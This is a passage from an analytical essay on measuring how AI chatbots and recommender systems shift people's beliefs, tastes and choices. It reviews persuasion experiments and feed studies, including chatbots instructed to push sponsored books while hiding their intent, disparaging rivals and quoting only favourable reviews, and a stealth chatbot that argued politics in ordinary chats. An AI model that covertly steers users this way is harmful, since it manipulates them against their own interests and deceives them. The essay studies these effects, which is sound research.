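Under the informed-preference standard, an assessor who has identified a false belief keeps the person's own values $u$, replaces the believed probabilities $p$ with the ones the best evidence supports, and works out what the person would then choose. The misled buyer would then value the shoes at €40 and would not buy them at €50. This judgment respects consumer sovereignty because the assessor corrects a belief about the shoes without changing the buyer's tastes.

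The standard can't decide between €40 and €56 for the buyer whose taste changed, because that buyer already knows the facts and both valuations meet the standard. It is also harder to apply when information changes tastes. A visit to a slaughterhouse, for example, may put someone off meat without teaching them anything new.

Being informed takes more than hearing only true statements. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows what a persuader can achieve with honest evidence. In its main example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. A prosecutor who wants convictions chooses the type of investigation but must report the result truthfully. He does best with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent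 ones.

Out of 100 defendants, the investigation points to guilt for 60, of whom 30 are guilty. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she sees an even chance that each of the 60 is guilty and convicts them all. She is right about 30 of them and about the 40 she acquits. That makes 70 correct verdicts, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The prosecutor gains a great deal, but the judge is no worse off. In general, a message can't leave a rational receiver worse off on average if she understands how the sender chose it, because she could always ignore it. This guarantee covers only the receiver, not the 30 innocent people she convicts.

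A seller can use the same method. At €50, the shoes are worth buying if they have at least a 0.75 chance of lasting. Suppose the seller publishes a quality test that every durable pair passes, along with a third of the others. Two thirds of all pairs pass, and three quarters of those last, so a pair that passes is worth exactly €50. Buyers who know how the test works are no better or worse off than without it. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same result for free trials, where a seller who designs the trial can take the buyer's whole gain.

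The guarantee fails for a buyer who doesn't understand how the seller chose the evidence. Suppose the seller has 16 honest reviews, eight saying the shoes lasted and eight saying they fell apart, and its assistant quotes only the good ones. A buyer who starts with no idea how durable the shoes are, and who treats the eight reviews as a random sample, would use a standard statistical rule to estimate the chance that the shoes last as (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. That buyer pays €50 and loses €10 on average, even though every review quoted was honest. A more suspicious buyer would realize that any seller with enough customers can find eight happy ones.

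People do seem vulnerable to selectively presented facts. Costello and colleagues told a standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Fact-checking rated about 6% of its claims as false, so errors may explain part of the remaining effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow write that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, limited rationality may be the reason. Quoting only the good reviews counts as manipulation on some accounts but not others. To apply the informed-preference standard to these buyers, an assessor has to correct false claims and add the facts the persuader left out.

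### Cases that don't fit neatly

Attention can change a choice while $p$ and $u$ stay the same. Ana may never have thought of paying for a feed until the preview brought it to mind. To test this, the assessor can show her all the options and see which she picks. If she goes back to the book, the preview worked by drawing her attention away from it.

Framing is harder to undo because there may be no false or missing information to correct. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 336 Americans the same accurate facts about defence spending through chatbots that presented them neutrally, as a case for cuts, or as a case for increases. On average, people's preferred budgets moved in the direction of the framing, though over half of the liberals resisted the chatbot that favoured increases. The study was exploratory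 and covered only one topic. An assessor could also show people the opposite framing and see where their answers settle. If their answers keep following whichever framing they saw last, they may have had no settled preference to recover.

Moral views rest partly on factual beliefs. If a chatbot persuades someone that eating eggs is wrong, an assessor can check what it told them about the lives of hens. Philosophers disagree about whether the remaining moral judgment can be true or false, and those who think it can have no agreed way to check. In practice, an assessor has to treat that judgment like a taste. Unlike with tastes, though, people often act on moral views against their own interests, so satisfying a moral view may not make its holder better off.

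Experience can reveal a taste or create one. Someone who goes to the opera may discover that they like it, which changes a belief about themselves, or may slowly come to like it, which Stigler and Becker would describe as a growing skill. Ratings after each visit would help tell these apart, since a discovery should show up after the first visit and an acquired taste should build over several.

Advertising may also act as a product itself. *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) treats an advertisement and the thing it advertises as complements, like films and popcorn, and assumes that preferences stay fixed. Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman had instead judged advertising by people's tastes before and after it. On Becker and Murphy's view, an advertisement can make people worse off and still sell the product. Suppose an advertisement for shoes makes a buyer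 feel shabby, which is as bad as losing €20 if they don't buy the shoes and €4 if they do. If the shoes were worth €40 to them before, buying now gives them €36 of value and avoids the €20 loss, so they will pay up to €56. At a price of €50, buying leaves them €14 worse off than if they had never seen the advertisement, but not buying would leave them €20 worse off. Buying is therefore the right choice, and the advertisement has harmed them without changing their tastes.

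Becker and Murphy's test for such harm is whether people would pay to see the advertisement or would need payment to put up with it. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker says that he and Murphy prefer to think of television programmes as compensation for the commercials. *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (Quiggin, 2006) concludes that most advertising is a bad by this test. The test is harder to apply to a shopping assistant, which may give useful answers and stir up discontent in the same conversation. People's willingness to use the assistant shows only that they expect the answers and promotion together to be worth having. To value the promotion separately, an assessor would have to offer the same assistant with and without it, and see which version people choose after trying both.

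## Measuring what a conversation with AI does to beliefs and choices

Researchers have run many experiments in which chatbots try to change what people buy, believe or give away. They usually assign people at random to the persuading chatbot or to a comparison group, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards must come from the conversation. This design is good for showing that the conversation changed something, but it is harder to tell whether it changed people's beliefs, their tastes or only their choices.

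### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 American e-book readers each pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers expected to receive the book they picked. The software chose a random fifth of the books to be sponsored, usually without telling the reader. On average, sponsored books therefore suited readers no better than the rest, and people choosing without any influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

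One group used a search page. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, which persuaded about equally well.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
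| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The warning and labels lowered the chatbot's success at persuading by 5.7 points, but this drop could be due to chance, which is discouraging for laws that rely on labels.

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the unlabelled persuader noticed any bias, but those who did usually named the right books.

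The chatbot praised nearly every sponsored title, but the best predictor of success was whether it made the others less appealing, either by attaching caveats and warnings or by describing them so flatly that nobody would have a reason to read them. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each chat. The chatbot rarely gave praise that was clearly false. A chatbot can do most of this without saying anything false, like the shoe seller who quotes only the good reviews.

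### Whether people wanted the book they chose

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots "generated genuine conviction", because people talked into books they didn't want would have been more likely to take the money.

That conclusion is too strong. The offer compares the chosen book with a dollar, but the relevant comparison is with the book the person would otherwise have picked. Suppose a reader values the sponsored thriller at 60 cents and would have picked a novel worth 90 cents to them. They take the dollar in either case. A second reader values the thriller at $1.20 and the novel at $1.80, and keeps whichever they chose. Steering led both readers to choose a book they value less, but neither loss shows up in the share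 who keep their book. Offering to swap the book for an unsponsored one would have been more revealing.

The keep rates also show that little was at stake. The catalogue's average price was $7.40, yet about two thirds of people preferred $1 to the book they had just chosen, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. Many participants were probably close to indifferent between the titles. People are easy to steer between options they barely care about, and the steering does them little harm. The 61.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot could persuade someone to choose the wrong mortgage.

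The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group, which could be chance. Only about a third of people had kept their book at first, so a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. Some may have corrected a belief about how good the book was. Others may have resented the steering, the explanation the researchers favour. That explanation fits the result in the group with labels, whose members changed their minds just as often although they already knew which titles were sponsored.

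The experiment shows a large change in choices. The chatbot's warnings about rival books probably changed some beliefs too, though nobody measured this. The experiment shows no sign of a new taste, because people who had used a chatbot were no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it, than people who had used the search page.

### AI against human persuaders

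In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In the first three of their four experiments, British adults rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

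| Human persuader | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

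The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to human speed and length, and it then tied with the coached debaters. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restrictions also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

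An earlier and larger study supports the same conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points. One told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, more than with any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals. But concentrating on facts also lowered accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o did so, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

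Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Giving the models people's prior opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. But in the bookshop, chats were more likely to succeed when the bot tied a sponsored title to the reader's stated tastes. Personalisation may matter more there because the right book depends on the reader, which isn't true of the facts about a tax.

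These shifts in opinion are probably mostly changes in belief, since opinions moved further when the AI made more factual claims. But a person's support for a policy depends on both what they believe it will do and how much they care about the result, and neither study measured the two separately. A long list of claims can also make a case look strong to someone who remembers none of them. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues are clearer evidence of belief change because participants directly rated how likely a factual claim was to be true.

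People are bad at telling which kind of influence they have received. In Costello's experiments, participants whom the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative than did participants whom it had argued out of one. In the 2026 debate experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether the listener felt lied to. So an assessor can't rely on users' reports that a chatbot taught them a lot.

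### Donations, spending and moral judgments

In Hackenburg's fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a human canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

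This result is a changed choice. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so it may have worked by changing people's beliefs, but the result doesn't prove that it did. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI versions that people said taught them the most were no better than the others at getting signatures.

Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones but donated about the same amount after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. A likely reason this differs from Hackenburg's result is that Cheung's chatbot was meant to advise, while Hackenburg's was instructed to raise money.

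Advice can also change what people do without changing their beliefs. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to receive figures on past inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI about inflation and their budget, both, or neither. The AI generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation forecasts affected their planned and actual spending, but largely did not change their uncertainty or their understanding of economics. The advice seems to have given people a plan, though not necessarily a good one, since someone who expects prices to rise may do better to buy a car now.

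The closest evidence to a taste change comes from a much smaller experiment. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly for scenarios that participants had not discussed in moral terms.

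The experiment has other limits besides its sample size. When people answer a question a second time, extreme answers tend to move towards the middle, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. The comparison scenarios had average ratings near the middle, so they can't rule out this explanation on their own, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do. Views on how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently. The chatbot may also have changed what people imagined about the case, for instance by suggesting that the relative had hidden talents. That would be a change in belief, so although the experiment makes a change in values plausible, it doesn't isolate one.

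### How long the effects last

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. In the longest follow-up, the researchers who ran the debate experiments surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the fundraising AI received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the conversation had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

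The small remaining effect helps in interpreting the original results, because people who were only trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep doing so for ten months. But an effect that fades can still harm people. A seller only needs the buyer's enthusiasm to last until the sale. Someone a chatbot talks into a two-year gym contract may lose interest within a month and keep paying.

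Fading also weakens the seller's defence. Ana's swap of her book for the feed was good for her by her new values, but if her fondness for the feed had worn off by the spring, the swap would look bad by both her original values and her later ones.

Many people now talk to chatbots every day, so the effect of hundreds of conversations may matter more than the effect of one, but researchers know much less about it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had information about the user from a questionnaire or earlier sessions, and others had none. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Familiarity might make people easier to persuade later, but the study didn't test this.

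### Whether experiments overstate influence in ordinary life

Participants in nearly all these experiments were paid to sit through the conversation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts that chatbots persuade people who are listening, but argues that paying participants skips the harder task of getting people's attention. He thinks shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

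In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. According to Simon, they estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest, given that AI conversations cost almost nothing to run.

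Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI systems, so their persuasive power should be visible outside studies, but he finds no evidence of it there. Covert influence is hard to observe, so failing to find it is only weak evidence that it is absent. A field experiment gives stronger support to scepticism about AI persuasion.

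Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Some of the other users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their opinions by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

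Lack of opportunity explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. But even among users who did see the argument, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. That counts against the idea that small nudges add up, although even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two such conversations.

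These results are good evidence that a company would struggle to change political opinions by slipping remarks into unrelated chats. They apply less well to a company that trains its model to persuade, since Velez and colleagues only gave their model a cautious written instruction. They apply least to shopping. People rarely bring up politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But someone who asks which running watch to buy has already raised the topic and is paying attention to the answer. The bookshop chatbot could likewise promote books without changing the subject, and it got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored title even when it hid its intent.

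Evidence from real shops suggests that chatbots affect what people buy. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 on a large international shopping platform. A chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. The comparison group had no live help at all, so the gain includes the ordinary value of getting an answer. Returns didn't rise and ratings didn't fall, which counts against widespread deception, though people may not bother to return cheap goods. The researchers, three of whom had worked for or advised the platform, say they can't separate the effect of information from that of persuasion.

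Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, tracked people from their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the websites they visited next. After a chatbot recommended a brand that users had shown no recent interest in, 7.2% of them searched for it within a week, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. The share who visited a shop's page for it rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Rival brands that the chatbot had not named barely gained. The simplest explanation is that people learned of the brand or remembered it, and their tastes did not change. But the recommendations were not randomly assigned, so some users may already have had the brand in mind. The data include no purchases, and both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which sells this kind of analysis.

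Competition could still protect users if they leave chatbots that try to steer them. Velez and colleagues found some support for this, as users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. In the bookshop, however, people who used a persuading chatbot were more satisfied than people who used the search page.

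## Measuring whether recommender systems change tastes

A new subscriber to a music service spends 5% of their listening time on jazz in January and 30% in June. The service may have given them a taste for jazz, but the same record fits several other explanations in which their tastes didn't change. Chatbot experiments have the advantage that a conversation starts and stops, whereas a recommender system makes small selections for each user every day, often for years, and changes along with the user.

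### What else could explain the change

| Explanation | What happened | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Different items on offer | The home page shows more jazz, and people play what is in front of them | Have everyone choose from the same list |
| Better information | The listener found out which jazz albums they would enjoy | Record expectations, then let everyone hear the albums before choosing |
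| Selection | People who already liked jazz asked for more of it | Assign recommendations at random |
| Ordinary drift | The listener made friends with a saxophonist | Compare with similar people whose recommendations stayed the same |
| The system learning | The listener always liked jazz, and the service took five months to notice | Test people on a list that doesn't depend on their history |

The system's own learning is the hardest of these to deal with because, as with Ana's feed, the record can look the same whether the system discovered a taste or created it.

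One experiment could deal with all five. Researchers would randomly assign listeners to a jazz-heavy feed or an ordinary one for several months. They would then stop treating the groups differently and ask everyone what they expect of the same 40 albums, which neither feed had played. Everyone would choose from these albums twice, first based on the covers and descriptions and then after hearing a few minutes of each.

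Suppose jazz made up 30% of listening in one group and 10% in the other while their feeds differed. When both groups choose from the common menu, they pick jazz 16% and 10% of the time, so 14 points of the original 20-point gap came from what the feeds showed people. After everyone has heard the samples, the figures are 12% and 10%, so another 4 points came from differences in what the groups knew. The remaining 2 points may be taste. The samples are needed because, as with the shoes, a new taste can also raise people's stated expectations.

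If $c(M,b,u)$ is the share of jazz that people with beliefs $b$ and tastes $u$ choose from menu $M$, the final comparison isolates

$$c(M,b,u_1)-c(M,b,u_0),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the tastes of the two groups. This is the taste part of the induced preference shift, the difference between a person's preferences after using an AI system and those they would have had without it. Strictly speaking, the experiment measures the shift from one feed to another. For a no-AI baseline, an estimate of how preferences would have developed without the system, it would need a third group with no recommendations at all.

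Researchers have so far carried out parts of this design.

### Viewing records

Companies record what their users watch, so the easiest study compares people who received a recommendation with people who didn't. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) show in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* how misleading that comparison can be. They fitted a model of choice to the viewing of two million Netflix users. For each title, they estimated the chance that a user Netflix had targeted with a recommendation would watch it, and compared this with the chance that an average user would watch it without one.

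Selection accounted for 51.3% of the gap, because the targeted users were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 41.9% arose because recommendations have more effect on the users Netflix targets, and only the remaining 6.8% was the effect of recommending the title to users at random. Attributing the whole gap to the recommender would therefore overstate its influence by about a factor of two.

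The researchers tested the model by randomly making some kinds of title more or less prominent, and its predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. This was a good test, but the model provides little evidence about taste. It summarises each user's viewing history as a current state of preference, which changes as they watch more. Watching a crime series may create a taste for crime series or may only reveal one, and the model predicts equally well in either case. Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Netflix, say they wanted to model how preferences evolve and were less interested in separating these two possibilities.

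More elaborate statistics don't reliably fix the problems with this approach. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities know about long-run effects. It cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, which randomly varied how many advertisements people heard. Methods that used only ordinary records often misjudged the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

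### Simulated viewers and automated accounts

In a simulation, researchers can control both the recommendations and the viewers. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users, each run by a language model, scrolled through a film site that recommended only action and horror. At intervals, they rated 500 randomly selected films. They came to rate action and horror films higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and generally gave lower ratings to very different genres.

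The simulation comes close to the common menu of the ideal experiment, but its subjects are simulated by a language model rather than being real people. Psychologists have long reported that people come to like what they see repeatedly, and a language model trained on human writing may just reproduce that finding. The researchers present the result as a sign that their simulation behaves realistically, which is a weaker claim than saying that recommendations change human tastes.

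Mathematical models have a similar limit, since they can't show that their assumptions about how tastes change are true. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) assume that people's preferences move towards whatever the system recommends, while the system wrongly treats those preferences as fixed. They find that an algorithm that mostly repeats what has worked can polarise its users, and that how much it experiments with other items has a large long-term effect. These findings are useful if the assumption is true. The simulated recommender that Carroll and colleagues used to study how to avoid such shifts has the same limit.

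Automated accounts test a real recommender on artificial viewers. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built bots from the watch histories of nearly 88,000 YouTube users, according to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing viewers, new study concludes*. Some bots then followed YouTube's recommendations and others ignored them. Relying only on the recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average.

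A bot has no tastes to change, so this method isolates what the system offers to a viewer with a given history. The results are good evidence that YouTube was not steering people towards extreme videos at the time, but they can't show what a person would have come to want after watching the same videos.

### Randomised feeds

Randomly assigning real people rules out selection and ordinary drift in tastes as explanations for differences between groups. In the MovieLens experiment, which randomised individual films for each user, Aridor and colleagues found that recommending a film raised a user's chance of visiting its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. Asking users what they expected of a film without recommending it had no such effect.

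The researchers conclude that the information in recommendations is of first-order importance, but the direct evidence is more mixed. Recommendations moved expectations where users had been most unsure, but had no detectable effect on average. These results may understate the effect, because the site could only ask again about films that people had not yet watched. On the other hand, some of what looks like the effect of information may be repeated exposure, because a recommended film could stay on the home page visit after visit, while a survey question mentioned a film only briefly.

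Watching a film also made users more certain about similar films, and people are more likely to watch films they feel certain about. Someone who tries one Korean thriller may therefore go on to watch ten solely because they have learned more about such films, like the operagoer who discovers an existing taste.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, ran a much larger experiment on an Indian short-video platform. For a month, two million users received randomly chosen posts in place of their personalised feed, while six million kept the usual algorithm. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, mainly attacks on India's Muslim minority. Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer of them and spent 35% less time on the platform. But when they did see a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it.

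Kalra's explanation for that last figure is that people who already liked toxic posts went looking for them when the feed stopped supplying them, not that the random feed gave people a taste for hatred. She supports this with a model in which preferences are fixed, so the model can't be evidence that they are. The users who had seen the fewest toxic posts before provide better evidence. The random feed showed them about 13 in the month, compared with 10 for similar users on the usual feed, and they shared no more than before. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were the same in both groups, with enough precision to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

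Some people worry that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to ever more partisan videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 people, in which the researchers manipulated recommendations on a site they had built to imitate YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views. The result makes rapid conversion unlikely but is weak evidence about the effects of a year of nightly viewing.

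Feeds designed to change political feelings can do so. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned social media users to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, and found that polarisation fell. Dislike of political opponents is not quite a taste, since it rests partly on beliefs about what they are like, but the finding is evidence that feeds can influence people.

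### Long holdback tests

A taste may take months to develop, but most company experiments last no more than a few weeks. Some companies therefore run holdback tests, in which a random group keeps an old version of the system while everyone else receives the updates.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that covered 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group stayed on a frozen recommendation algorithm while the other received updates. The group that received updates watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. Its viewing was also slightly less concentrated on the biggest hits, with much of the shift going to moderately popular titles.

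The researchers, all Netflix employees, explain this with a model in which every viewer's tastes stay fixed and the system gets better at finding the right title. Consistent with that model, users watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, if shorter). The effects on viewing were stable or grew over the 60 days. Developing tastes would also produce that pattern, but Netflix kept improving the software throughout the test, so a growing effect could mean that viewers were changing, the software was changing, or both. The two groups also never chose from the same home page.

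In some much longer tests, the early effects later reversed. Sigerson and colleagues describe what happened when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, chiefly those against clickbait and pages that exist to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

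Viewers may have learned what to expect from the site, rather than lost their appetite for trash or grown sick of it. When Microsoft deliberately made its Bing search results worse, users first worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Their beliefs about Bing changed slowly because they needed many searches to notice that the results were worse.

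The specialists say such reversals are rare. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. If new features often created tastes that took months to develop, one might expect the early and late decisions to differ more often. This is only weak evidence against such tastes, though, because a feature's effect can double without changing the decision, and most people in these tests had presumably used the platforms for years.

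### What remains after the difference ends

The strongest available test is to take two groups that were offered different items, offer them the same ones, and see whether they still behave differently. If they do, the items on offer can't explain the difference, provided that both groups really are choosing from the same set.

Google's advertising researchers developed methods for this type of question. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", lasting changes in how inclined people are to click on the advertisements beside their search results. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper their article summarises, traces these changes to the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on. People click more after seeing useful advertisements and learn to ignore advertisements after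 seeing bad ones. So even a lasting change in how people respond to identical items may reflect a change in what they expect rather than in what they like.

A campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform shows how a feed can stay different after an experiment ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling people to go to bed. For a week in 2022, it boosted these videos in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. Each user could receive at most one boosted showing, and fewer than one in five people in the treatment group saw a reminder at all. The group nevertheless used the app 14.75% more at night that week, and its night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

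Luo and colleagues argue that people kept staying up after the boost ended because the campaign had retrained the algorithm, not because the celebrities had given them a taste for it. On this account, users' reactions to the videos revealed an interest in entertainment that the system had underestimated, and it went on recommending more of what they liked. Consistent with this, games and other categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained a larger share of recommendations over the next eight weeks, while books lost share.

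But the changes were small. Games made up about 4.1% of recommendations instead of 3.9%, a difference that seems too small to keep people awake. Users also watched a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category. The algorithm may have become better at choosing within each category, or users may have become keener to watch. Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation, and the breadth of the effect makes it plausible, but only showing all users the same set of videos could have settled the question.

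During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their attitudes didn't detectably change. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments that didn't reduce polarisation. One showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts.

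Those experiments took the algorithm away from people who were already using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of introducing it. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the change, in percentage points, among users who switched feeds compared with similar users who did not.

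| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The changes from switching the algorithm on are all statistically significant, while none of those from switching it off are. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because the switching-off comparison had about three times as many people. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side didn't change in either comparison. In a University of St.Gallen summary, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

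Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed probably explain the asymmetry. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began following them, so their posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. In the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher among people who had switched the algorithm on than among people who had never switched. The algorithm can therefore keep influencing what people see after they turn it off. Leaving a platform altogether also removes the followed accounts, which may be why some experiments that paid people to leave have found political effects.

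This is the best evidence so far that a feed can have effects that switching it off does not undo. It is somewhat indirect, though, because nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. The two columns describe different people, and those in the first had chosen the chronological feed over the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result, but people who choose that setting may react differently to an algorithm in ways that a survey doesn't capture.

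Even if the effect lasts, people's values may not have changed. Someone who sees more posts about crime may give it a higher priority because they think there is more of it. Their opinion may also depend on seeing such posts every day. To test for a change in tastes or values, researchers would have to put everyone on the same feed, with the same followed accounts, and see whether their differences last.

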